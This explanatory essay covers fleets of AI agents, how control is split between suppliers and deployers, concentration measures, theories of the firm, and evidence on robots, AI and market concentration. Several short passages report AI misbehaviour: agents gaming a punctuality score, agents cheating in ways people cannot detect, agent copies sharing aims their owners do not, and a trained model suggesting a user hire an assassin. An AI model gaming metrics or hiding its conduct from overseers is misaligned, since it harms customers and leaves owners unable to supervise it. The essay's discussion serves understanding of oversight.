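# Automation, market concentration and the control of large fleets of AI agents

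## What is a fleet of AI agents, and what does it mean to control one?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. Some agents exist only as software, such as one that reads an insurance claim, looks up the policy, writes to the claimant and issues the payment. Others run a machine, such as a truck that drives itself between two depots. Organisations used to have to hire more people to do more of this work. Agents weaken that link. If they weaken it enough, the firms that run them may grow at the expense of the rest, and a few organisations may come to direct very large numbers of agents. That would matter for prices and wages, and also for safety and law, because whoever directs ten thousand driverless trucks does not need ten thousand drivers to cooperate.

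How likely this is depends partly on what "direct" means. One company may own a truck, a second may write the software that drives it, and a third may tell it where to go.

### Agents, fleets, deployers and suppliers

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and lists common features of agents: they plan and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal set by a user. It separates an agent's action-space (what it may access) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself when and how to act). A truck that drives unaided but only on one motorway has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy.

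*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agent products, each of which had to meet four conditions. It had to work with minimal oversight. It had to break a high-level objective into parts, which in practice meant using a software tool at least three times without help. It had to change its surroundings, which meant having write access to a computer. And it had to cope with vague instructions across a range of tasks. A driverless truck would fail the last condition because it only drives. That hardly matters for questions of control, because with the truck, as with the claims software, someone set it going, someone can change how it behaves, and ideally someone can stop it.

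A fleet is many agents that run on shared software and answer to one organisation. If a million people use the same company's assistant, their assistants share software but are not a fleet, because each person gives their own orders. Ten agents that one firm buys from ten suppliers are not a fleet either, because they have no common software. In a fleet, one instruction can redirect every agent, and one software change can alter them all. A fault in the shared software can also affect every agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that when firms copy the same agent, its errors may be more correlated than human errors and so fail to average out. The paper considers copying between firms as well as within them, so the same fault could appear in more than one fleet.

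The deployer is the organisation that puts agents to work and sets their tasks. The supplier is the organisation that makes and updates the model or driving software the agents run on. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal use, and a "provider" as one that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. "Provider" is a broader term than "supplier", because a company that builds an agent around another company's model and sells it under its own brand is legally a provider, while the model's supplier is still the company that made it. A company can also be both supplier and deployer, as when the developer of driving software runs its own taxis.

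### Who can decide what

The owner of the machine or account, the platform that assigns work, and the customer can each hold some of the control, in addition to the deployer and the supplier. The table shows the usual division, though it varies by contract.

| Party | What it can usually decide | How it can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How agents behave in general; what an update changes and when it arrives; which roads, tools or uses the software permits | Disable the software, for one deployer or for all |
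| Owner of the machine or account | Who may use the truck or log in; sale, lease and repair | Take the truck back, or close the account |
| Deployer | The task, destination and timing; each agent's permissions; which steps need a person's approval | Recall its own agents, if the software allows it |
| Platform that assigns work | Which job goes to which agent, on what terms; who may take part | Send no more jobs |
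| Customer | Whether to order, what, and by when | Cancel the order |

Even control over a driverless vehicle's route is divided. The deployer picks the destination and departure time, the supplier decides which roads its software may use, and the software picks the lane and speed. The driverless-vehicle industry has had to formalize such distinctions. According to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, an industry standard treats dispatching, which means choosing destinations and start times, as separate from remote driving, in which a person steers the vehicle from afar using its cameras and other sensors. The standard also separates dispatching from remote assistance, even where one employee does both jobs.

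Software agents show the same division. Staufer and colleagues examined HubSpot Breeze, a product businesses use to set up agents for their own workflows, as a case study. OpenAI supplies the model, which HubSpot's platform selects automatically. The business fills in a template and chooses which actions need approval. A change in a database can then trigger the agent to run in the background without anyone's approval. Neither HubSpot nor the business fully controls, or can fully see, what the other contributed to the agent.

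The division matters most when a deployer needs to stop an agent, because much of the deployer's control depends on what the product's maker has built. Of the 30 products in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four, including Breeze, had none that the researchers could find, although the agents ran autonomously. On some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so a firm with one misbehaving agent among 400 would have to halt the other 399 too. The index relied on public documents as of the end of 2025, so some of those products may have had controls that their makers never described, but a deployer that cannot find a control is not much better off than one that has none. IMDA advises organisations to check, when they take on an outside product, whether it gives them enough control, for example through access keys with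 a narrow scope and logs of what each agent did. If it does not, IMDA suggests that they consider another product, build their own or narrow the task.

### Two ways to count the same industry

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of an industry's sales or capacity. The simplest measure is the combined share of the top four firms. It is easy to read but crude, because an industry split evenly among four firms scores 100%, and so does one where a single firm has 97% and three others have 1% each.

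The Herfindahl-Hirschman index tells those two markets apart. To calculate it, square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The four equal firms score 2,500, and the lopsided market scores 9,412. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, the maximum. The US Department of Justice's explainer, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, classes markets above 1,800 as "highly concentrated" and those between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. When firms with shares of a% and b% merge, the index rises by 2ab. In an example from ProMarket (2024), a firm with 15% of a market merges with one that has 10%, which raises the index by 300, from 1,800 to 2,100.

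In a hypothetical trucking industry with 100 carriers, each with 1% of the capacity, the top four hold 4% and the index is 100 × 1² = 100. But if all the trucks drive themselves, and two suppliers each provide the software for half of them, the index calculated by software supplier is 50² + 50² = 5,000, nearly three times the "highly concentrated" threshold. Measuring only the carriers' shares would show a very fragmented industry and miss the concentration in the software that drives the trucks.

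The two indexes can also move separately. If one supplier wins customers until it serves 90% of the trucks, the software index rises to 8,200 while the carriers' index stays at 100. Because no firm has bought another, there is no merger for regulators to review.

A similar pattern already exists in software agents. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. This counts products, not sales or agents at work, so it does not give an index figure. Nine of the 30 products let the customer choose among suppliers, which should make switching easier. Even so, one supplier's price rise, outage or safety lapse can affect many products at once.

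### Concentration, market power and control

Even if two suppliers serve everyone, it takes separate evidence to show that they can charge what they like, and further evidence to show that they run the industry.

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above cost without losing its customers. Economists often measure it by the markup, the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit. Two suppliers may have very little market power if a carrier can change software over a weekend, because each will undercut the other to win the business. Hadfield and Koh also point out that firms that use agents can be large without having market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers.

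Market power can also turn up where concentration looks low. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine in order to burn its coal. The two sign a long contract, but nobody can list in advance every impurity that might matter. Ten years on, the trouble turns out to be ash. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to dig and dearer to burn, and the contract may well permit it. The mine can now demand a high price for cleaner coal, since hauling coal from anywhere else would cost the plant a great deal. Economists call this hold-up. A country might have a hundred coal mines and a tiny index, and this plant would be no better off. (A competition lawyer might reply that the true market is one mine and one plant. That is fair, and it shows how much any index depends on where somebody drew the market's edge.)

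Control is the ability to decide what the agents do, which is different from markup and market concentration. Volunteers who give away driving software and push updates to every truck charge no markup but have a good deal of control. A supplier that sells software at a high markup and keeps no access to it afterwards has little control. A leasing company could own half the trucks in the country, a high degree of concentration, and have no say over where any of them goes. A carrier with 1% of the industry may have full control of its few hundred trucks.

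### Who decides when the contract is silent

The coal mine's leverage came from a decision that the contract did not cover. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm on decisions of that kind. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which are everything else. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a set number of copies of a book. The book sells better than expected and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't mention. Whoever owns the press makes that decision. Residual control rights are the rights to decide how an asset is used when neither the contract nor the law specifies it, and owning an asset means holding these rights. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* adds custom to contract and law as a limit on them.

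In the formal model, two firms sign a contract at one date and take production decisions, q₁ and q₂, at a later one. Those decisions are too complicated to describe in advance, so all the contract can do is settle who owns what. In between, each manager makes an investment, a₁ or a₂, that the contract cannot specify either. Manager i ends up with a benefit

Bᵢ[aᵢ, φᵢ(q₁, q₂)]

which depends on the manager's own investment and, through the function φᵢ, on what both firms' assets end up doing. When the later date comes the two sides can bargain freely, so the assets go to their best use whoever owns them. Ownership changes the split of the gains, because an owner can refuse. Each manager sees this coming and invests accordingly. In Hart's example the plant might avoid the mine's doorstep and build midway between several mines, at the price of dearer transport. Or it might buy the mine, but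 then a mine manager with a good idea needs the new owner's permission to try it, and has less reason to come up with one.

*Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard's study of American trucking carriers, reports a convention of "no forced dispatch", under which a driver who owns the truck may turn down a load. A company driver can quit, but the carrier keeps the truck. Some leases appear to sign away an owner-driver's right to refuse, but carriers do not enforce those terms. The study also distinguishes residual control from the residual claim, which is a stake in what the truck is worth afterwards. A carrier with control but no such stake would have an incentive to send the truck on jobs that wear out the engine.

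A driverless truck complicates the rule because it consists of two assets with two owners. The carrier owns the vehicle, and the supplier usually owns the software and licenses it to the carrier. Suppose the supplier decides, after a crash elsewhere, that its software will no longer drive in heavy rain, and the licence does not mention rain. The carrier has the residual right to send its truck out, but the truck stays in the yard because the supplier has the residual right to change the software. Hart remarked that buying the coal mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, since the manager could still hold up the new owner. A carrier whose trucks can run on only one supplier's software is in much the same position, so owning the vehicles gives it less control than it seems to. A carrier keeps more control if it can switch suppliers or put a human driver back in the cab.

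The right to control an agent and the ability to do so also do not always go together. A deployer may have every right to halt an agent but no means of doing it, while a supplier may be able to halt every agent in the country without a clear right to do so.

A forecast that "a few firms will control the agents" could mean several things, and the evidence for them differs. Will automation shrink the hundred carriers to ten, or will all hundred survive but depend on software from two suppliers? If the carriers stay independent, can they leave a supplier they dislike, and at what cost? Who decides what to do when something unforeseen happens that the licence doesn't cover? Does whoever has the right to stop a fleet also have the means to stop it, and know enough about what its agents are doing to act in time? The number of carriers comes first, because economists have long had reasons to expect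 new machinery to favour firms that are already large.

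## Why might automation favour large firms?

The oldest argument for expecting automation to favour large firms is that they can spread the setup costs over more output. Before a carrier can save money with driverless trucks, it has to refit the depot, connect the driving software to its booking system, train staff to monitor the trucks and pay a lawyer to read the licence. A carrier with 200 trucks may pay little more for this than a carrier with 20, and it spreads the cost over ten times the miles. Economists who study AI agents have added other arguments. Agents produce data that can improve every copy, they may make a large organisation easier to run, and an agent that is good at one trade may be useful in several.

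### The fixed cost of automating

The fixed cost of adoption is what a firm must spend to use a technology at all, however little it then produces. A firm gains from automating when

q × s > F

where q is its yearly output, s is the saving on each unit and F is the yearly fixed cost. Suppose driverless trucks would cost a carrier $2 million a year in fixed costs and save it 50 cents a mile. It breaks even at 4 million miles, which is 40 trucks if each covers 100,000 miles a year. A carrier with 30 trucks would lose $500,000 a year by automating, and a carrier with 400 would gain $18 million.

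This rule puts the threshold slightly too high, because it holds output still. A carrier whose costs drop by 50 cents a mile can cut its price and win more freight, so automation might pay for a firm that starts with 38 trucks. Firooz, Liu and Wang, in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, allow for this by comparing profits. In their model of an economy with many unequal firms, a firm automates when

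πᵃ − πⁿ ≥ z × φ

Here πᵃ and πⁿ are the firm's profits with and without robots, φ is its productivity, and z is a number that each firm draws at random. z varies because conversion is easy for some firms and hard for others, so a few small firms automate and some large ones don't. The fixed cost, z × φ, is higher for more productive firms. They still automate more often, because a firm's revenue rises faster than its productivity under the values the economists chose to fit American manufacturing.

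Fixed costs also give small firms a reason to merge. Two carriers with 25 trucks each could not justify driverless trucks on their own, but together they would clear $500,000 a year. They could instead share the cost by contract and stay independent, if they can agree on who pays for what and whose trucks the technicians fix first.

Suppose a supplier takes on the fixed costs and rents out the driving by the mile, at a price that saves the carrier 15 cents a mile. A carrier with one truck would gain $15,000 a year by renting. Owning is more profitable than renting only if 0.50q − 2,000,000 exceeds 0.15q, which happens above 5.7 million miles a year, or about 57 trucks.

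| Trucks | Yearly gain from owning the system | Yearly gain from renting it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$1,950,000 | $15,000 | Rent |
| 30 | −$500,000 | $450,000 | Rent |
| 40 | $0 | $600,000 | Rent |
| 60 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | Own |
| 400 | $18,000,000 | $6,000,000 | Own |

Renting lets the small carrier automate, but it still saves less than the big one. The 400-truck carrier saves 50 cents on each extra mile and the renter saves 15, so the big carrier can underbid the renter on any load they both want. The gap depends on the rental price, which depends on how hard suppliers compete. Suppliers also have large fixed costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that training an AI model is mostly a fixed cost, while running agents on it is mostly a variable one. Renting therefore moves much of the fixed cost, and the advantage of size that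 comes with it, from the deployer to the supplier.

### What happens when automation gets cheaper

In a hypothetical industry, one carrier has 400 trucks, ten carriers have 30 each, and nobody rents the technology. When automation saves 50 cents a mile, only the big carrier automates. Cheaper hardware then raises the saving to 60 cents, which lowers the smallest fleet worth automating to about 33 trucks. The ten small carriers still cannot afford it. The big carrier's advantage over them has grown by 10 cents a mile, so it cuts its prices and takes some of their freight, which increases market concentration.

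If the saving rises again, to 70 cents, the threshold falls below 29 trucks. All ten small carriers then automate, and the big carrier loses its advantage in the cost of an extra mile, so concentration may well fall. Economists call the growth of existing users of automation the intensive margin and the arrival of new ones the extensive margin. Timing also matters, because if the small carriers have each shrunk to 27 trucks by the time the saving reaches 70 cents, they will be below the threshold and won't automate.

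Firooz and colleagues found both effects in their model. As robots get cheaper, the largest firms' share of sales rises at first, but once medium-sized firms can afford to use robots widely, a further fall in price can reduce it. When the model is fitted to American manufacturing, the growth of existing users still outweighs adoption by medium-sized firms. The largest firms' share of employment rises by less than their share of sales because robots do some of the extra work, so measuring these firms by employment alone would miss part of their growth.

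Cheaper installation also mostly helps newcomers, while cheaper running costs help firms that have already automated, at least until the newcomers arrive. If the fixed cost falls from $2 million to $1 million, the 400-truck carrier saves money but has no new reason to cut prices, because each mile costs as much to drive as before. The threshold for automating, however, falls to 20 trucks.

### Data that improve every copy

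A firm that runs agents also collects a record of what they did. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents at work produce data, the firm uses the data to train better agents, and the cost of each further unit falls. A firm whose costs keep falling as it grows can go on undercutting smaller rivals. (A network effect is something else: there, a service becomes more useful to each customer as other customers join.)

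Having more data may not give large firms much of an advantage, because data often bring diminishing returns. When a shop uses past sales to estimate average demand, its statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Going from 10,000 observations to 40,000 halves the error, but halving it again takes 160,000. A rival with a quarter of the data has only twice the error, and may not lose many customers as a result.

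Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to keep improving with more data long after a person would have stopped learning from it. They also argue that a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents at once, whereas human managers pass on what they know slowly and only in part. Rare events show why both differences might matter. Suppose a hazard turns up once in 10 million miles and each truck drives 100,000 miles a year. A carrier with 40 trucks meets the hazard about once in two and a half years, while a carrier with 4,000 trucks meets it about 40 times a year. After each update, all the larger carrier's trucks can handle the hazard a little better, including those that have never encountered it.

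The advantage of copying is hard to dispute. Endless improvement is more of a conjecture, and Hadfield and Koh offer no measurements of agents at work to support it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, cite research showing that AI models improve with data and computing power along a power law. But the shop's square-root rule is also a power law, under which each further halving of the error takes the same multiple of the data. For AI models, that multiple can be very large. The argument may still hold because small improvements are sometimes worth a lot. If a regulator allows driverless trucks only once their crash rate falls below a fixed limit, the first firm to meet the limit saves the full cost of drivers, while a firm that just misses it saves nothing.

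The software supplier might gain more from driving data than any carrier does. A supplier that pools data from all its customers can send the same update to someone with one truck as to a carrier with 4,000, so the small carrier benefits from miles that its competitors drove. Data would favour the large carrier only if it could keep its records to itself and had the means to retrain the software on them. Many carriers will have signed away exclusive use of their records and will never have had the means to retrain the software.

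### Why firms stop growing

If size brings all these savings, one would expect firms to keep growing until only one was left. The economist Frank Knight saw this puzzle in 1933, when he wrote that the chance of monopoly profit offers a "powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion of the firm" (quoted in Hadfield and Koh).

Austin Robinson in 1934 and Ronald Coase in 1937 attributed the limits on firm size to the difficulty of coordination. Coase started from the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices, haggling, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. A firm avoids these costs by doing the work itself under a manager's orders. But managing also has costs, which rise as the firm grows, so the firm stops expanding when organising one more piece of work inside costs as much as buying it outside. Later economists added other limits, including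 knowledge that is hard to pass on, employees with interests of their own, and bureaucracy.

Canback reviewed this literature in *Limits of Firm Size* and concluded that the disadvantages of size are significant, although nobody had measured them coherently. According to Canback, the number of employees a firm can manage effectively limits its size. That number has stayed remarkably steady even as firms' assets and output have grown. If Canback is right, a technology that lets a firm do more work without hiring more people could let firms grow much larger.

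Several traditional limits on firm size seem to come from human traits. People speak slowly and know more than they can put into words. Most would rather not be working, so firms have to supervise them or pay them by results. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and Hadfield and Koh note that designers could, in principle, build agents with no tendency to shirk.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest version of this argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). Patel imagines a company in which AI does every job, including the chief executive's. Patel assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can, and is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

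Patel argues that a company has to find and train each good employee separately, but can copy a good AI worker as often as it has the computers to run it. It can therefore spend heavily on training that worker, because the cost is spread over thousands of copies. It can also copy a whole team that works well together, or even its boss. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, sees the company through filtered reports and cannot personally oversee some 200,000 employees. An AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which could report back everything they learned. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the AI chief executive, because a single good decision could be worth billions. Firms would then be set apart by data and know-how that rivals cannot copy, rather than by labour. General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers,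 but hiring them does not give it Tesla's driving model or the hours of driving used to train it.

Patel says that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when people act on someone else's behalf but have aims of their own. That conclusion is too hasty, because copies with the same aims may have little conflict with one another but can still all want something the firm's owners don't. Patel partly concedes this when discussing shareholders, who would know as little as they do now while the AI managers knew everything.

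### Agents with the wrong aims

Hadfield and Koh give a more general reason for doubt. A designer cannot write down everything an agent should care about, for the same reason that the power plant and the coal mine could not write down everything about the coal. A dispatcher told to "get more loads there on time" knows not to do it by turning away every difficult customer, but an agent trained on a punctuality score may do just that. Hadfield and Koh also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure computer code and found that it would then suggest that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, although nobody had trained it to give such advice.

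Firms would still have to pay for supervision, even if agents never get bored or slack off. Somebody has to check whether agents are pursuing the right goal, and Hadfield and Koh warn that agents could cheat in ways that people cannot detect. Firms would also have to get agents to cooperate. If one agent is scored on the number of customers served and another on fuel saved, their goals will conflict, much as those of sales and operations departments do.

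Errors matter more when an agent is copied, because the copies share them and they do not average out. If 400 human dispatchers each misjudge the demand for trucks, independently and by similar amounts, the error in their average estimate is only about a twentieth of a typical dispatcher's error, since the square root of 400 is 20. Averaging the estimates of 400 copies of one agent does not reduce the error in this way.

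Testing a model thoroughly costs about the same whether a firm runs ten copies of it or ten thousand, so testing is another fixed cost that a large firm can bear more easily. But a large firm can also lose far more from a fault that its tests miss. How many copies a prudent firm would run therefore depends a good deal on how reliable the tests are.

### Cheaper contracts between small firms

Coase argued that a firm does work itself when this costs less than buying it on the market, and agents could lower both costs. Shahidi and colleagues observe that markets are expensive to use because of tasks such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, which agents might do at very low cost. If agents make it easier to buy from other firms, a firm has less reason to do things itself.

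Suppose a carrier repairs its trucks in its own workshop. Each repair costs $100, plus $30 for management. An independent garage that specialises in repairs would charge $90, but finding the garage, agreeing on a price and checking the job would cost another $50. The carrier keeps its workshop because it costs $130 per repair, against $140 for the garage. If AI agents then cut both overheads by 80%, the workshop costs $106 and the garage $100, so the carrier closes the workshop. Although both overheads fell by the same proportion, they no longer outweigh the garage's lower repair cost. If the carrier were the more efficient repairer, it would keep the workshop. Cheaper coordination inside firms, which is Patel's main point, therefore does not by itself determine whether firms grow or shrink.

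How much easier agents can make contracting depends on what people want from them. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. The seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, and can tell an agent so in a sentence. The buyer cares about schools, noise, light, the journey to work and dozens of other things, some of which they have never put into words. By the same logic, small carriers could soon leave ordinary loads to agents, since a load of gravel has a weight, a destination and a deadline. Choosing a partner for the next ten years would be much harder to delegate. Easier contracting can also produce too many offers. When AI makes it easy to write job applications, employers receive too many and find it harder to pick good candidates. Firms choosing between freight offers could have the same problem.

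Nor do cheap contracts put an end to hold-up, since even 10,000 clauses will not cover a problem that neither side thought of.

### Knowledge that stays local

Friedrich Hayek described another kind of obstacle in 1945, when he argued against central planning of whole economies. Much of the knowledge needed for good decisions, he wrote, is about particular circumstances, such as which journeys would otherwise run empty or half full. The people on the spot have this knowledge, but they often cannot explain it, and it would be out of date by the time they had explained it to a planner. A large firm has the same problem on a smaller scale, which is one reason to leave decisions, and sometimes ownership, with local managers.

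Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turned Hayek's argument into a model, using Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership. Suppose a headquarters works with two local managers, each of whom runs a depot. The managers put in effort that no contract can specify, and afterwards everyone bargains over the proceeds. In the model, each party receives the average amount it would add if the three joined the business in random order. A given manager joins last a third of the time, and joins when only headquarters is there a sixth of the time. The other half of the time, headquarters has not yet joined, and the manager can earn only what his or her own property allows.

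Let W be the value of a little more effort by a manager when all three parties take part. Let v be its value when the manager works with headquarters and has the use of just one depot. The manager's reward for that extra effort is then

- W/3 + λv/6, if headquarters owns both depots;
- W/3 + v/6 + αv/2, if each manager owns a depot.

The number λ is the factor by which directing both depots together multiplies the value of the effort, and α is the fraction of v that the manager could earn alone. Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could earn a fifth of v alone, coordination has to make effort more than 60% more valuable. (Central ownership can be better even below that line, because it always encourages headquarters to put in more effort.)

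This assumes that headquarters can use a depot it owns. If a depot is worthless without the manager's knowledge, and the manager cannot pass that knowledge on, headquarters gains nothing by owning depots. Managers work harder when they own their depots, so ownership should rest with them, as Hayek concluded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig believe that AI undermines this conclusion by letting firms record and copy local knowledge. Walmart's central analysts, who have sales data from all its shops, may know more about a shop's surplus stock than a local shopkeeper once did. Once headquarters has the local knowledge, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again, and strong gains from coordination favour central ownership.

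Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. In a restaurant franchise, headquarters understands marketing and supply chains, while much of what the local owner does is already in the franchise manual. An owner with good AI might forecast demand and manage stock without headquarters, and might then see less reason to pay the franchise fee. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation task as teams without it. He also expects AI to spread quickly. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. This is evidence that many people can get the tools, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a small firm that uses them can beat a large firm that has them too.

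The disagreement is over whose knowledge AI makes easier to copy. In trucking, sensors can record which warehouse gates are too narrow and how long each customer keeps a truck waiting. That strengthens whoever holds the records relative to the drivers who used to know these things. But sensors don't record that a customer is about to retire and would like to sell the business to someone local. People may also keep such knowledge to themselves, or not bother to acquire it, if they expect their employer to copy it and then manage without them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation could weaken the incentive to build skills.

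### One firm in many industries

A firm can also grow by moving into other lines of business. Hadfield and Koh give two reasons why agents might encourage this. First, what an agent learns in one field may carry over to another, which computer scientists call transfer learning. Second, if coordination becomes easier, a firm can keep many unrelated skills in-house without spending too much time coordinating them.

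*Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2020) presents a model to explain the internet conglomerates that grew through acquisitions. Firms in the model own scarce capabilities that make them competitive in various markets. They can merge and pool their capabilities, split and divide them, or acquire capabilities that nobody owns yet. The paper looks for industry structures in which no such move would be profitable. It finds an upper and a lower limit on the size of the largest firm, and both rise abruptly as different markets come to value more of the same capabilities.

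As more markets come to value the same capabilities, the range of markets a firm can enter could grow suddenly, even if the underlying change is gradual. Random networks behave in a similar way. Imagine 1,000 markets, with links placed at random to represent pairs that value the same capability. When markets have half a link each on average, the largest connected group contains a few dozen markets at most. When they have two links each, about 800 of the 1,000 belong to one group. At first, new links join small clusters to each other, but soon most of them join clusters to the same large one. A firm that expands by following shared capabilities would have a few neighbouring markets to enter in the first case and most of the economy in the second.

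Hadfield and Koh describe the result for agents as a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that span many industries. The limits in the model support a slightly weaker claim, because a jump in the lower limit means the largest firm must be big but does not by itself determine how many specialists survive alongside it. The model also depends on capabilities being scarce. If a supplier rented the same versatile agent to everyone, the scarce capability would belong to the supplier, and a haulier and a baker could both use the agent to plan deliveries without one having to buy the other.

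Patel takes the case for breadth to its limit by asking why an automated firm would ever pay another firm's markup when it could copy the right team and do the work itself. Yet Patel does not think that one "gigafirm" must take over the economy. A firm needs an outside test of its plans, and profits and losses in a market provide one. The more a firm makes for itself, the fewer outside prices it has to compare its own costs with. A carrier that closed its workshop can find out what a repair should cost by asking three garages, but if it had bought every garage, it would have no outside price to check against.

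## Have robots and AI made industries more concentrated?

American manufacturing became more concentrated while it was adopting robots. From the late 1990s to 2012, the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose from about 40.5% to 43.5%, while their share of employment stayed fairly flat. Since the early 2000s, the number of robots per thousand workers has quadrupled, and the relative price of a robot has fallen by about 40%. Firooz and colleagues, whose fixed-cost model appeared in the last section, start from these two trends. We would expect both if large firms automate first, sell more, and need few extra workers to do it.

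Automation and concentration both rose in American manufacturing over the same two decades, but that doesn't show that one caused the other, because much else changed too. A better test is whether concentration rose most in the industries that automated most.

### Robots in American factories

Firooz and colleagues ran that test on 12 manufacturing industries from 2007 to 2018. In each industry they took the firms whose shares trade on the stock market and measured how much of the group's sales and employment belonged to the top 1%. They then estimated

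Yⱼₜ = β log(robotsⱼₜ) + γⱼ + δₜ + εⱼₜ

Yⱼₜ is the top firms' share in industry j in year t, and robotsⱼₜ is the number of robots per thousand employees. γⱼ accounts for lasting differences between industries, δₜ accounts for anything that affected every industry in the same year, and εⱼₜ is what remains unexplained. β measures how much the top firms' share rises when their industry adds robots faster than others do. For sales, β was 0.021. An industry whose log robot density is one standard deviation above average would have a top-1% share about 5 percentage points higher. The average share is about 31%.

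Something else might drive both numbers in this estimate. If a new process makes the leading American paper companies more productive, they may buy robots and win customers in the same year, even if the robots didn't bring in the customers. To get around this, the economists used robot density a year earlier in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which adopted robots before the United States did, partly because their populations were ageing faster. A Finnish paper mill's use of robots shouldn't depend on how well an American paper company is doing. The economists kept only the part of American robot use that European robot use could predict, a method called instrumental variables. β rose to 0.038, so a one-standard-deviation increase in robot use corresponds to an increase of about 9 percentage points in sales share (the paper's introduction rounds this to 10).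 For employment share, the estimate was small and could easily be zero.

One standard deviation is 2.36 on a log scale, or more than ten times as many robots per worker. Doubling an industry's robots goes with a sales share for the top firms that is about 2.6 percentage points higher on the European method and about 1.5 points higher on the simpler one.

The sample is also small, with only twelve industries, and it leaves out carmaking, a heavy user of robots, because it had fewer than ten listed firms. The sales estimate differs reliably from zero and the employment estimate does not, but the two do not differ reliably from each other, so the evidence that top firms grew without hiring is only suggestive. European robot use predicted American robot use only weakly, although a test designed for weak predictors still found the link with sales. European robots might also affect American concentration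 in another way, by driving weak European firms out of business and shifting their customers to large American firms. Firooz and colleagues think this effect is small, because American companies' affiliates in the five countries had sales worth only about 3.4% of their parents' in 2020. Even so, they decline to call their estimates direct evidence that robots cause concentration.

When the economists fit their model to American manufacturing and cut the price of robots in it by 40%, the model produces about 49% of the observed rise in sales concentration and about 25% of the widening gap between sales and employment concentration. That 49% would be about one and a half points of the three-point rise in the top four firms' share. This shows that the effect of fixed costs is large enough to matter, but it does not rule out causes that the model omits, such as offshoring or a slower spread of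 know-how from leading firms to the rest.

The pattern of adoption fits the fixed-cost explanation fairly well. In American survey data from 2016 to 2018, 5.1% of firms in the top percentile by employment used robots, compared with 1.7% of firms a little above the middle. Results from Europe are also consistent with this explanation. *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (Stiebale, Suedekum and Woessner, 2020) found that, among manufacturers in six countries, robots raised productivity most at firms that were already the most productive. Those firms' markups and profits rose, while the profits of weaker firms tended to fall.

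### AI before and after 2019

The early evidence on AI was similar to the evidence on robots. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, studied listed American firms from 2010 to 2018. Firms that used AI in those years usually hired people who could build it, and the paper measured each firm's investment in AI by the share of AI specialists in its workforce. Large firms were more likely to invest in AI and to grow when they did, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

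Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, repeated this exercise and extended it to 2025. Firooz and Liu also worked on the robot study. They used online job adverts instead of workforce data, measuring a firm's AI adoption by the share of its adverts that required AI skills. Across all American adverts, this share rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to over 2.5% in 2025. They then tested whether industries where the share grew more also saw larger changes in concentration and markups, after controlling for each industry's broad sector and its initial sales, employment and wages. The table shows the changes in concentration and markups associated with one standard deviation more growth in AI hiring, in industries with at least five listed firms.

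| Change in the industry | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +30% | +0.6% |
| Average markup | +5.3% | +4.2% |

The link with concentration has almost disappeared. The later estimate for the top firm's share has a standard error of 1.3 points, so even the upper end of the usual margin of error is less than 3 points, far below the earlier estimate of 8. The link also almost disappears when the economists include industries with fewer than five firms.

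The link with markups is less robust than it looks in the table. In the wider set of industries, it appears for 2019 to 2025 but not for 2010 to 2018. The economists also calculate markups from sales and the "cost of goods sold", an accounting item that usually leaves out overheads. A company that replaces some production staff with software, and books the software as an overhead, will seem to have raised its markup even if its total costs and prices haven't changed.

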